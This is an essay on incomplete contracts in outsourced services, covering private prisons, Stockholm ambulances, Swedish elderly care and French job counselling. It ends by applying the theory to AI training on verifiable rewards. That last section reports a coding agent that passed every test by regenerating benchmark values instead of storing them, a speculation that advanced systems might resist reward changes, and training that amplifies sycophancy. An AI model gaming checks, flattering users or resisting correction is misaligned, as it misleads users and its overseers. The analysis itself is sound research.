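| Drugs found | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Positive drug tests | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Formal complaints of all kinds | 72.6 | 121.5 |
| Deaths | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The contract prisons also had 17 per cent more uses of force, and they locked inmates in their quarters 101 times in four years, compared with 11 times in the Bureau's prisons. Fights were about equally common in both. The contract prisons had fewer cases of disruptive behaviour and sexual misconduct.

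Several of these numbers are hard to interpret. Finding more contraband can mean that a prison has more of it or that its staff search better. Staff in the contract prisons confiscated 4,849 mobile phones, compared with 400 in the Bureau's prisons, but two contract prisons accounted for 82 per cent of the 4,849. At Big Spring in Texas, passers-by on a public road threw phones over the fence until the prison put up a net. At Adams County, the number found rose from 8 a year to 561 after the company tightened security following the riot. Assaults on staff are probably a better measure, though one prison in Georgia accounted for 29 per cent of those in the contract prisons.

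The GEO Group, one of the three companies, called the comparison "apples to oranges". Foreign nationals, from about 90 countries, made up 96 per cent of inmates in the contract prisons, compared with 12 per cent in the Bureau's prisons. The Bureau itself warned against comparisons for much the same reason. GEO also argued that contract prisons had done as well or better, and listed twelve measures on which it said they did better. Most of these match the inspector general's figures, but GEO claimed that contract prisons had fewer uses of force, while the inspector general found that they had more.

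The objection about populations is a good one, but it also undermines GEO's own list. Foreign nationals who speak little English may file fewer complaints whatever the conditions. The low death rate may reflect the inmates' age and health, and the inspector general did not examine the quality of medical care. The Bureau suggested that violent incidents often start with cultural and language misunderstandings, which could explain some of the assaults without any fault of the companies. But a company that knows its inmates will speak Spanish can hire guards who speak it too, so part of the language problem at a prison like Adams County resulted from staffing decisions.

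The same difference makes the savings uncertain. A contract prison cost $22,488 a year per inmate, about 8 per cent less than the $24,426 at a Bureau prison. That gap roughly matches the earlier estimate. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cautioned against concluding that contract prisons were cheaper, because the two kinds of prison held different inmates and offered different programmes.

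### What the monitors checked

The Bureau kept two monitors at each contract prison. Every month they worked through a checklist of about 70 items, seven of them on health care. The seven included whether staff had followed the procedure for biohazards and had fingerprinted inmates who died, but none covered whether inmates were getting basic medical care. One prison had no full-time doctor for eight months, and its monitors recorded full compliance on all seven items. When the Bureau's specialists made their annual visit, they found 11 failings. Staff had not followed up positive tuberculosis tests, and some inmates with hepatitis C had not received the drugs that doctors had prescribed.

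The contract required this care, and the specialists could prove from the records that inmates had not received it. A buyer can therefore lose verifiable quality because it doesn't pay anyone to check often enough. A contractor may also save money by accepting the penalty for a known failing instead of fixing it. At Reeves County in Texas, an earlier audit raised the concern that deductions for vacant medical posts cost the contractor less than filling them would have.

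The government itself sometimes cut costs. The Reeves County contract set no minimum staffing from January 2007 to March 2009 because the Bureau wanted a lower price. The Bureau added a minimum for guards after a riot. A warden employed by the Bureau might have faced the same pressure to cut costs.

The inspectors also found a real gap in the contracts. Two of the three prisons they visited were holding new arrivals in segregation cells, normally used for punishment or security, for about three weeks until ordinary beds came free. The inmates had done nothing to warrant it. The Bureau and the companies had both read the contracts as counting segregation cells among the ordinary beds, and the companies had no right to refuse inmates. After the inspector general raised the matter, the Bureau's director had the inmates moved and changed the five contracts that needed it. The Bureau acted much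 faster than it did over Spanish speakers, perhaps because this gap was embarrassing and cheap to fix.

Inspectors still find failings in private immigration detention. *ICE inspection flags 22 deficiencies at private New Jersey detention center* (Terpstra, 2026) describes problems that Immigration and Customs Enforcement inspectors documented at Delaney Hall in Newark. *ICE Fined Contractor Over Security Failures* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that federal inspectors found problems in four of five uses of force by staff at a CoreCivic centre in New Mexico, as well as a three-hour gap in the monitoring of people in segregation. Neither report compares these centres with public ones. Inspections also mostly catch breaches of written standards, so they are less useful for judging quality that the standards don't cover.

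### Paying by the day

The best-designed study, Mukherjee's *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (2021), tests whether being in a private prison delayed an inmate's release. It uses changes in capacity in Mississippi, which opened, expanded and closed private prisons between 1996 and 2004 and paid a daily fee for each occupied bed.

A direct comparison would mislead, because the men in private prisons were younger and had longer sentences. State law required private beds to be at least 10 per cent cheaper, so the state filled them first, and a new private prison was full within two weeks. Two men with the same sentence for the same crime could therefore have different chances of going to a private prison just because one arrived before a prison opened and the other after. For each man, Mukherjee counted the private beds that opened during his sentence,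 minus those that closed. She used this count to predict his chance of going to a private prison, and tested whether men with a higher predicted chance served longer.

Being in a private prison added about 90 days to a man's time served, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 141. The method assumes that new beds affected release dates only by moving men into private prisons. That assumption would fail if, for example, extra space made the parole board less eager to release people. Still, Mukherjee got similar estimates when she controlled for each man's record and when she matched pairs of similar inmates.

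In her model, each extra day earns the company the fee P less its daily cost C, and delaying a release by d days costs it Md² in effort and risk. The company gains most at

d = (P − C)/(2M).

If an extra day brings in $18 and M is 0.1 (both figures are invented), the company holds an inmate for 90 extra days. If closer monitoring doubled M, the company would hold the inmate for 45 extra days.

This problem differs from that of hiring cheap guards, whose good judgement suffers because the government doesn't pay for it. The government pays for days in prison, so the company has a reason to supply too many of them. In the crudest case, a prison company in Pennsylvania paid two judges more than $2.6 million to lengthen sentences and send the offenders to its juvenile facility. Mukherjee also cites a Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist, which found that young people stayed longer in privately owned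 treatment centres than in public ones.

A private prison company in Mississippi couldn't decide when to release inmates, because release required a unanimous vote of five state employees on the parole board. But the company's guards wrote up breaches of prison rules, and the board took those into account. In private prisons, 46 per cent of inmates had at least one such infraction, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. After Mukherjee controlled for the inmates' characteristics, a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points remained. The infraction records start in 2000, after most of the changes in prison capacity, so this comparison can't use those changes to guard against bias as the main design does.

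The companies also may not have meant to delay anyone's release. Badly paid, inexperienced guards might write more misconduct reports because they have more trouble, or private prisons might record misconduct more carefully. Holding a man for another three months brings in extra money only if his bed would otherwise be empty. Mississippi's private prisons were nearly full, and the state sent new inmates as soon as it could, so the profit from delay must have been small. The delays therefore look more like a side effect of cheap staffing than a plan to bill for more days.

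Whatever the motive, the delays cost the state money. Mukherjee estimates that they cancelled out 48 per cent of the savings, comparing the extra 4.8 per cent of the sentence that inmates served with a price 10 per cent lower. The 90-day figure implies a larger loss. At her prices of $45,000 a year for a private place and $50,000 for a public one, the extra 90 days cost about $11,100 per inmate. Inmates who went to private prison served 2.65 years on average. Without the delay they would have served about 2.4 years, and the lower price would have saved the state about $12,000 per inmate. By this calculation, the state kept less than a tenth of the expected savings.

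Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending. About a quarter of the men committed a new felony within three years, and her main estimate is that private prison raised that share by 1.7 percentage points. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1, so the study can't rule out a substantial change in either direction.

### How well the model fits

The evidence from prisons supports the model's premise better than its predictions. Plenty of evidence shows that contracts leave out things that matter and that companies save money on those things. Whether inmates end up worse off overall is much less certain, and some of the evidence points the other way. Charles Logan's survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, published in 1992, found that the private prison was the best. Among the older studies of reoffending that Mukherjee reviews, two from Florida found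 no difference between private and public prisons, while one from Oklahoma and one of young offenders found more reoffending after private custody. None of these four reoffending studies properly accounted for how governments choose which inmates go to which prisons.

The model allows quality to be higher or lower under private ownership, so a good private prison doesn't refute it. A sharper test is whether private prisons do worst where their contracts are vaguest. Complaints counted by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General provide a rough check. Per 10,000 inmates, contract prisons had 12.9 complaints a month about staff, compared with 6.2 in the Bureau's prisons, and about the same number about medical care (14.3 and 14.1). That is roughly what the model would predict. But contract prisons also had more complaints about food (2.1 compared with 1.2), which is among the easiest things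 to specify in a contract. However, the Adams County contract didn't specify which dietary guidelines the company should follow.

Hart and colleagues thought in 1997 that prisons probably come close to meeting the conditions under which public ownership is better. They were most confident about maximum-security prisons, where guards rely on the threat of force and a contract can do little to specify how they should use it. Governments seem to have been cautious about privatizing these prisons already, since only 4 of the 88 private prisons in a 1995 census were maximum-security.

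None of these studies isolates the effect of control that the model predicts. Private and public prisons differ in who may approve a cost cut, but they also differ in wages, unions and inmates, and any of these could explain a difference in quality.

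## Ambulances, elderly care and other outsourced services

Stockholm's ambulances allow a fairer comparison of private and public provision than prisons do, because callers can't choose between a public and a private crew and dispatchers ignore who owns the vehicle. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied about 1.1 million trips between 2009 and 2016 and found that private ambulances were cheaper and faster, but that their patients were more likely to die.

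### What Stockholm paid for

A public company ran the ambulances in two parts of Stockholm County, and for-profit firms bid for the other five. The winners received a fixed annual sum for five years, though until the 2011 auction a small part of the payment depended on the number of patients. The county could fine a firm if its crews weren't ready to leave within 90 seconds of an emergency call, if an ambulance was out of service, or if a crew lacked a nurse with a specialist master's degree. It monitored travel times but didn't fine firms for slow ones. Fines could not exceed 3 per cent of the contract's value, and none depended on what happened to the patients.

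After the 2011 auction, the county paid the private firms €93.90 for an hour of ambulance cover and the public company €116.70. The private price was about 20 per cent lower, and buying every hour at the public rate would have cost roughly €6.2 million more a year. This comparison is rougher than the one between patients, because the public company mainly served the inner city and the private firms the suburbs and countryside, where an hour of cover may cost more or less to provide.

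### Two neighbours who call an ambulance

Patients in the suburbs were also younger and healthier, and in the raw figures private patients were less likely to die. Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore divided the county into rectangles of about 190 by 130 metres and compared patients within the same rectangle. Suppose that two neighbours call on different days with equally urgent problems. The first gets a public ambulance from the local station. When the second calls, that ambulance is out with someone else and the next nearest one is private. About 16,000 rectangles had patients of both kinds. For each outcome, such as death within three years, the equation is

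outcome = α + β · private + year + month + priority + ε,

where α is a separate constant for each rectangle, "private" is 1 for a private ambulance and 0 for a public one, and ε covers everything else. The number of interest is β, the difference that a private ambulance makes.

If the dispatcher's choice was close to random, the two groups of patients should be similar before the crew arrives. Knutsson and Tyrefors compared them on 36 characteristics, including age and earlier diagnoses. Two of these differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, about what chance would produce, and both differences were tiny.

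Private ambulance crews set off 8 seconds sooner than public crews, who took 108 seconds on average. The drive to the patient took public crews 12 minutes and private crews about a minute less. But public crews then got patients to hospital faster, so the total time was similar.

### How many more patients died

| Time since the trip | Died after a public ambulance (%) | Increase with a private ambulance (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
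|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 6.8% |
| 1 month | 5.80 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 2.4% |
| 6 months | 12.90 | 0.11 | −0.11 to 0.33 | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 17.58 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.51 | 1.5% |
| 3 years | 30.66 | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.71 | 1.4% |

The main result, a 1.4 per cent higher risk of death within three years, is a relative increase. People who need ambulances are often old and ill, and almost 31 per cent of them die within three years anyway. A private ambulance raised that share by 0.42 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 240 trips.

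The confidence interval for the relative increase runs from about 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that each year of private ambulance service led to 420 extra deaths within three years, assuming 100,000 private trips a year. The interval implies a range of about 130 to 710 deaths. The trips in their data average closer to 80,000 a year, which would give about 340 deaths.

Their most cautious valuation counts a year of these patients' lives as a tenth of a healthy year. On that valuation, the lost years of life were worth €10 million annually, more than the €6.2 million saved. Outsourcing might still have been worthwhile, but only with that valuation and an effect on deaths near the bottom of the confidence interval, where the loss would be about €3 million.

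The result changed little when Knutsson and Tyrefors controlled for the exact hour of each call, or used only places where public and private ambulances were about equally common. A more serious limitation is that only the patients were randomly assigned, and the study compares one public company with two or three private firms. If the public company had unusually good managers, its patients would have done better for reasons unrelated to ownership, and studying more patients wouldn't reveal this.

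The figures also help explain why survival is hard to put in a contract. With only one year of trips, the margin of error would have been about twice the effect. The county would have needed several years of data and then another three years to see who survived, and a five-year contract would have ended by then.

### Patients left at home

Private crews left 13 per cent of their patients at home, compared with 10 per cent for public crews. Private crews also chose a vague diagnosis more often and recorded fewer heart and circulatory problems, though they recorded just as many cardiac arrests, which are hard to miss. Their patients were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be in hospital a day later, which suggests that more than a third of the extra patients left at home needed a hospital bed.

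The firms earned nothing by leaving a patient at home, because their payment was fixed. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the cause was cheaper staffing. The contract required a nurse with the right degree, but it couldn't require her to be well rested or good at spotting a mild stroke. According to employment records, about 21 per cent of private staff left their firm each year, compared with 13 per cent at the public company. The gap was about half as large after 2011, so some of it may be due to the firm that lost its contract that year. The private firms' specialist nurses had somewhat lower school grades. Private staff earned about 10 per cent more a year but worked at least 17 per cent more hours, so their hourly pay was lower. Newspapers reported that one firm hired its own staff through a subsidiary to get round the legal limit on overtime.

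This evidence shows that the firms saved money on staff and that their crews made worse decisions, but not that the savings caused the worse decisions. Good nurses might have preferred a public employer, although Knutsson and Tyrefors found some evidence against this: nurses moved from public to private employers at about the same rate as they moved back, with no clear difference between the two. Tired crews might also have left patients at home to finish the job sooner, even though the firm gained nothing from it.

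It is also doubtful that patients left at home account for all the extra deaths. If they did, being left at home would have to have raised their risk of dying within three years by 0.42/0.0322, or about 13 percentage points. Knutsson and Tyrefors consider this plausible, because studies of heart and stroke patients find that proper treatment cuts deaths by 26 to 65 per cent. But such patients make up only about a fifth of the patients public ambulances take to hospital, and people one crew would take in and another would leave at home are presumably less ill than average. It seems more likely that the effect was smaller, such as the 4 points implied by the bottom of the confidence interval, or that private crews also did harm in other ways.

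### Whether a stricter contract helped

The results fit the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model, but they could also come from a badly written contract that a more competent buyer would have improved. Stockholm changed its requirements substantially in 2017, so this can be tested. *Upphandla bättre* ("Procure better"; Tyrefors 2024), a grant application to the Swedish Competition Authority, proposed repeating the comparison with data from 2017 to 2023. The project is hosted by IFN, a Stockholm research institute, and runs until July 2027. Its IFN page, *Procure Better*, reports no findings yet.

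If the gap in deaths has closed, the county could have protected much of the lost quality from the start. If it remains even though the firms meet the new requirements, a contract probably can't secure the crews' judgement. The price matters too, because Knutsson and Tyrefors expect a more detailed contract to leave private firms much less room to save money.

### Swedish elderly care

Swedish nursing homes seem to show the opposite result. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) covers 276 municipalities from 1990 to 2009, 85 of which started to put elderly care out to tender during those years. Contractors received a fixed fee per resident, usually for about four years. The municipality decided who got a place, so a firm couldn't turn away the frailest applicants. None of the contracts depended on mortality, which is too erratic in a single home to be a fair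 measure.

The municipalities that opened up were richer and more urban, and already had lower mortality, so Bergman and colleagues compared changes in mortality among people over 70 with changes among people in their sixties, few of whom live in nursing homes. In an invented example, deaths in these municipalities fall by 5 per cent among the over-70s and by 3 per cent among people in their sixties, an extra fall of 2 points for the older group. If the extra fall elsewhere is 0.3 points, the estimated effect of opening up is a fall of 1.7 per cent.

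That was the main estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.9 per cent. It is again a relative change, and it applies to everyone over 70, only about one in nine of whom lives in a nursing home. If all the benefit went to residents, it would add about four weeks to the two years a new resident can expect to live. The cost per resident also fell by 1.7 per cent.

The study measures the effect of opening the market, not of living in a private home. Even in 2009, the municipalities that had opened up put only about a quarter of their beds out to tender. About half of elderly people are in nursing homes shortly before they die. If only the residents of tendered homes benefited, their death rate would have had to fall by about 13 per cent to produce the measured effect. That is a lot to expect from a change of management, so innovation by private firms is unlikely to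 be the whole explanation.

Competition could explain more, because it might also have improved the homes that the municipalities still ran themselves. But it doesn't always raise quality. Bergman and colleagues cite a study by Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage of Britain's National Health Service between 1991 and 1997, when hospitals competed for contracts at negotiated prices. Like the Swedish care firms, they competed on price. Waiting times, which the health service measured, got shorter, while quality that nobody measured and published got worse.

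One difference may be that Swedish municipalities had a lot of freedom to choose contractors until the law became stricter in 2008. They could avoid firms with bad reputations, and a good reputation was valuable to a firm because the market was growing. Relatives may also have helped by noticing bad care. According to Bergman and colleagues, Shin-Yi Chou found that American for-profit nursing homes provided worse care than non-profit ones to residents who had dementia or no close family, but not to others. About three-quarters of residents in Swedish nursing homes have dementia, so they especially need someone else to notice bad care.

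The contracts may also have paid for things that keep people alive. If a municipality requires enough staff on duty at night, for instance, meeting that requirement probably prevents some deaths, whereas setting off 8 seconds sooner doesn't help a patient whom the ambulance crew then wrongly leaves at home. Bergman and colleagues didn't compare deaths under different contract terms, so this is a guess. The municipalities may also have made other changes for their oldest residents when they opened the market, and the comparison with people in their sixties wouldn't remove the effect of those changes.

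### Hospitals in Lombardy

In the Italian region of Lombardy, public and private hospitals receive the same fixed price for each type of case, and patients can choose between them. *Do Public and Private Hospitals differ in Quality?* (Moscone, Siciliani and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on nine measures, including deaths, emergency readmissions and waiting times. In the raw data, 6.6 per cent of heart attack patients in private hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 9.4 per cent in public ones. But private hospitals may have treated patients who were less ill. To allow for this, the researchers used each patient's distance from home to the nearest hospital of each kind, which affects where people go but should have little to do with how ill they are.

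Most of the differences then disappeared. The death rate after heart attacks was still 3.5 percentage points lower in private hospitals, while the emergency readmission rate after hip replacements was 3.6 points higher. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing nine measures.

This isn't strong evidence that the public and private hospitals were equally good. The estimates are so imprecise that even a gap of 3.5 points was barely statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a gap of one or two points. Patients' freedom to leave may have protected quality, but since both kinds of hospital kept what they saved on each case, they might just as well have skimped to the same extent.

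### Job seekers in France

The French case is a randomised experiment in which the buyer paid partly for results. In *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014) followed 43,977 people at risk of long-term unemployment. A computer randomly assigned each person to the usual service, an intensive programme run by the public employment agency, or a similar programme run by private firms. Both intensive programmes promised weekly meetings and no more than 40 clients per adviser, instead of the usual 120.

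After six months, the public programme had raised participants' chance of having left unemployment for a job by 10.2 percentage points, from about 20 per cent, and the private programme had raised it by 4.5 points. The public programme cost about €657 per person, while the private firms could earn €3,000 to €3,947 per person, depending on the region. The firms received 30 per cent of this for enrolling someone, 35 per cent if the person found a job within six months, and the rest if the job lasted another six months.

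These terms gave the firms little reason to provide the full service. If the maximum payment was €3,500, of which €2,450 depended on results, good counselling that raised a client's chance of a job by 10 percentage points brought in at most €245 extra, much less than the €657 that counselling cost the public agency. A firm could make more money by enrolling many people and doing little for them, since about one in five would find a job without intensive help.

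The private firms enrolled 40 per cent of the people assigned to them, compared with 32 per cent in the public programme. In an earlier version of the paper, *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job-Seekers* (2012), Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand found no sign that firms picked the easiest clients, but concluded that they made minimal effort to place some of those they enrolled. The private programme did especially badly with the most employable people, who were the most likely to earn the firm its bonus without help. Saving effort probably doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the private firms also arranged more meetings than usual. Behaghel and colleagues suspect that some firms had not yet mastered the work, and note that private advisers didn't penalise clients who stopped looking for a job.

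### When quality suffers

| Service | What the buyer priced or measured | What it left unpriced | Who could judge quality | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm ambulances | Hours of cover, quick departures, nurses' degrees | Crews' judgement, survival | Hardly anyone, and patients couldn't choose | Cheaper and faster, but more deaths |
| Swedish elderly care | A place for each resident, on agreed terms | Survival | Municipalities and relatives, over months or years | Fewer deaths and a lower cost per resident |
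| Lombardy's hospitals | Each case treated | Survival, readmissions | Patients and their doctors, imperfectly | No clear difference between public and private |
| French job counselling | Enrolment, jobs found and kept | Effort on each client | Clients, partly | Less than half the benefit per participant, at a higher price |
| British hospitals, 1991–97 | Treatment at negotiated prices, waiting times | Much of the quality of care | Few people, because little information was public | Shorter waits, but worse unmeasured quality |

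Every buyer left something important unpriced, so that alone isn't enough to predict harm. The ambulance firms and the French job counsellors could save money or effort by neglecting what the contract left out. So could the Swedish nursing homes, but the municipalities that hired them dealt with the same contractors for years and could switch to others. If an ambulance crew wrongly leaves a patient at home, she may never find out that another crew would have taken her to hospital.

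Good results on the measured part of a service are weak evidence about the rest. In Stockholm, a county official who looked only at response times would have preferred the private firms. Measured results are a better guide when the measured and unmeasured parts of a service are complements, as staffing levels and survival may be in a nursing home.

The five cases differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The wider review by Andersson and colleagues found that outsourcing worked better where contracts were easier to write, which fits the ambulance case. Elderly care fits less well, because kindness and attention to a resident with dementia are about as hard to specify in a contract as a nurse's judgement in an ambulance.

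## Verifiable rewards compared with fixed-price contracts

A developer who trains a coding model on test results is in much the same position as a Stockholm official who looked only at response times. Both have a good measure of part of the work and know little about the rest. A prison contract and a training run match in other ways too:

| Prison contract | Training on verifiable rewards |
|---|---|
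| The government, which buys the service | The developer, which trains the model |
| Inmates, who live with the result | Users, who have to read and maintain the code |
| A specification that a court can enforce | The checker |
| A fixed price for meeting the specification | A reward of 1 for an output that passes |
| The company's freedom to choose its guards | Every feature of the output that the checker ignores |
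| Renegotiation | A new reward and more training |

The match between specification and checker is close but not exact. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish what people want, the requirements they write down, and the evaluator that accepts or rejects the work. In one of their examples, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, and the result passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its users supply. Similarly, the Adams County contract didn't say how to count the guards.

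Tests can also fail to enforce a written requirement. In procurement, violating such a requirement is a breach, like Esmor's failure to provide required training, and a court may punish it later. AI training has no such later penalty, so a written requirement that no test enforces affects the reward no more than one nobody thought of, although a model may still follow it if it appears in the prompt.

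The comparison is harder to make for control. The developer owns the model and can reject any output, so the model looks more like a public warden than a private prison company. But a warden needs approval to replace the guards, while a model in training produces huge numbers of outputs that no person approves. The developer therefore has all of the formal authority, the right to decide, but only some of the real authority, the capacity to do so in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites this distinction from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

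### No rent and no bargaining

Contractors in the Laffont–Tirole model earn rent partly because they can turn a job down, an option an AI model doesn't have in training. The update rule subtracts the average reward from each reward (r − r̄), so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the update. The lump sum a in a procurement contract therefore has no counterpart in training.

Even the size of the reward may not matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that also divides r − r̄ by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three of eight outputs pass, each pass gets a weight of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77, whether a pass earns 1 or 100.

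The developer may know as little about what the model can do as a government knows about a contractor's costs, but it doesn't have to pay the model a rent for that information. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a principal-agent model of this kind for language models. The designer sets both the reward and the computing budget, each copy of the model produces whatever earns the most reward within that budget, and the designer doesn't have to make taking part worthwhile for the copies. Without rents, the developer has no reason to offer a menu of contracts, and its only reason to use weak incentives is that strong ones may harm unpriced quality.

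Changing a reward is also cheaper than changing a contract. A prison company could demand payment for dropping a harmful staffing change, but a developer who finds that a reward encourages tangled code can replace it without anyone's consent and has to pay only for the extra training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a much more advanced system might resist such a change, so that designers would in effect have to compensate it for accepting the change. The update rule has no equivalent of the resentment in Hart and Moore's theory, because an output's weight depends only on its own score and the scores of the others in its group.

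### What inspection can find

Unlike a prison monitor, a developer doesn't need to prove anything to a judge. If its engineers think a program is tangled, they can simply give it a lower score. For the developer, the gap between observable and verifiable quality therefore depends mostly on whether a person or another program can assess quality with little enough effort to do so for every output in training.

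The developer could in principle inspect every output, but expert time is scarce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who use an AI judge as the source of reward and ask experts to correct it on a small sample. If the judge overrates a rare kind of bad output, a sample of ordinary outputs will probably miss the mistake. If these bad outputs are one in 10,000, an expert who reads 1,000 outputs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of them. If training then multiplies their odds by 10,000, they will make up about half of the model's outputs.

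Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that a developer can't tell from the prompts, outputs and scores in the training records alone whether some of the passing outputs are wrong, because the records would look the same if every passing output were right. Somebody has to audit the outputs themselves, just as the auditors at Adams County couldn't rely on CoreCivic's headcounts alone.

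### Who pays for effort

A fixed price means b = 1 in the payment rule. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, b = 0, because the developer pays for the computing and a correct answer earns 1 whether the model generates 300 tokens (pieces of words) or 30,000. The model gets no extra reward for using less computing, whereas a prison company with a fixed-price contract keeps the money it saves by hiring cheaper guards. In its incentives for effort, training on verifiable rewards is therefore closer to a cost-plus contract with a bonus for passing than to a fixed-price contract.

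A penalty on length rewards a model for leaving things out, much as a fixed price rewards a contractor for cutting costs. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard version, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − δL, where δ is a small charge per token. If the charge is 0.1 per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.95 and one of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6. Leaving out a comment therefore raises the reward, as long as the answer stays correct. A reward for finishing quickly would have a similar effect.

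The length penalty favors harmful cuts as much as harmless ones, just as the prison company's accounts record both as savings. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model that predicts search queries. The model may answer briefly because the user's intent is obvious, or because it is producing a popular query without using the input. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model's reasoning disappeared too quickly for it to maintain the quality of its predictions.

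Without a length penalty, length is another dimension the reward doesn't measure, and it can rise or fall. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), outputs kept getting longer during training, partly because the training loss gave more credit to longer sequences. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment on audio questions in which ordinary GRPO training shortened outputs almost to nothing. Developers also usually set a maximum length. Tokens within the limit carry no penalty, but an answer that needs more fails, so different parts of an answer may still compete for space.

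### What replaces cost

If a model keeps no savings, unpriced quality must change for some other reason. To find it, suppose that training simply tilts the starting model towards outputs with a high reward. The probability of each output y becomes

p_η(y) = p₀(y) e^{ηr(y)} / Z,

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, r(y) is the reward, Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and η measures how hard training has pushed. At η = 0 the model is unchanged. This is the exact solution if the developer maximises the average reward minus a standard penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training only approximates it.

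Let q(y) be some quality of the output, for instance 1 if a program is clean and 0 if it is messy. As η increases, the probability of an output changes at the rate p_η(y)(r(y) − E[r]), where E is the average under the current model. Multiplying by q(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

dE[q]/dη = E[qr] − E[q]E[r] = Cov(q, r).

Expected quality therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and reward. It rises if better outputs tend to score higher and falls if they tend to score lower. Slightly different forms of the formula appear in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) and in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it to explain why training can make a model more likely to agree with users who are wrong. The formula has no term for the resources needed to produce quality.

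Take two models that pass the tests 40 per cent of the time (the figures are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and clean | 10% | 30% |
| Passes and messy | 30% | 10% |
| Fails and clean | 36% | 24% |
| Fails and messy | 24% | 36% |
| All clean code before training | 46% | 54% |
| Covariance of clean and passing | −0.084 | 0.084 |
| Clean code when 80% of outputs pass | 32% | 68% |
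| Clean code when every output passes | 25% | 75% |

The tilt multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the mix of clean and messy code among them never changes. A quarter of model A's passing programs are clean at the start, so a quarter of all its programs are clean once they all pass. Mroueh showed that an idealised version of GRPO works the same way.

The two training runs would look identical to someone who saw only the scores. But before training, the developer can tell the models apart by having people read a sample of outputs and checking whether the clean ones pass more often.

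Most of model A's passing programs may be full of special cases, while its clean programs overlook unusual inputs. In model B, the habits that produce clean code may also make it correct. Shapira and colleagues call a verifiable reward that favours bad outputs a specification failure, because a correct checker should distinguish good outputs from bad ones. But model A's tests may do exactly what the developer intended. Clean code becomes rarer only because the starting model's clean programs tend to fail.

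In the earlier toy example of a contractor, the sign of c + k determined whether a stronger incentive lowered quality, but here the sign of the covariance does. Training resembles choosing among contractors more than giving one contractor a reason to cut corners. The developer could get nearly the same result without training, by taking eight outputs from the untrained model A and keeping one that passed. At least one would pass 98 per cent of the time, and about 26 per cent of the programs the developer ended up with would be clean.

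The rule also applies to correctness if the checker makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a checker by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a share m of the outputs is correct, the covariance of correctness and reward is m(1 − m)J. More training therefore makes the model more accurate if J is positive and less accurate if J is negative.

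Three complications matter in practice:

- Difficulty. If 40 per cent of outputs pass, no kind of passing output can become more than 2.5 times as common. But if only one output in 10,000 passes, and it does so by exploiting a hole in the tests, then pushing the pass rate to 100 per cent makes every output exploit the hole. Unpriced quality is therefore in more danger on tasks that the model can hardly ever do properly.
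- Partial credit. With a graded score, quality can rise at first and fall later. Suppose that half the outputs are clean and all of those score 0.6, while nine in ten of the messy ones score 0.3 and the rest score 1. Clean outputs score higher on average, so their share rises from 50 to about 59 per cent. But all the perfect scores belong to messy outputs, so with enough pressure clean code disappears. Shapira and colleagues describe the same possibility. A pass-or-fail reward on a single task rules it out.
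- Easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks may get code that is both clean and correct, which creates a positive correlation across tasks. Training doesn't change which tasks the developer sets, so only the covariance between outputs for the same task counts.

### How real training can differ

The tilt assumes that training can adjust each output's probability separately. In a real model the same parameters affect many outputs, so making one passing program more likely may also make similar programs more likely, including ones that fail. This can change the mix of passing outputs. Moya and colleagues derived a formula for this change for right and wrong answers that both pass, and it applies equally to clean and messy code. Part of the change comes from what they call leakage, in which the adjustment that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour passing wrong answers even more. The other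 part always favours the passing wrong answers and grows with their share.

Their formula implies that, in a very simple case, whichever passing kind of program was more common at the start would increase its lead over the other. In this case, each of the four kinds of program in the table is a single output with its own adjustable parameter. Model A would end up with less than 25 per cent clean code and model B with more than 75 per cent.

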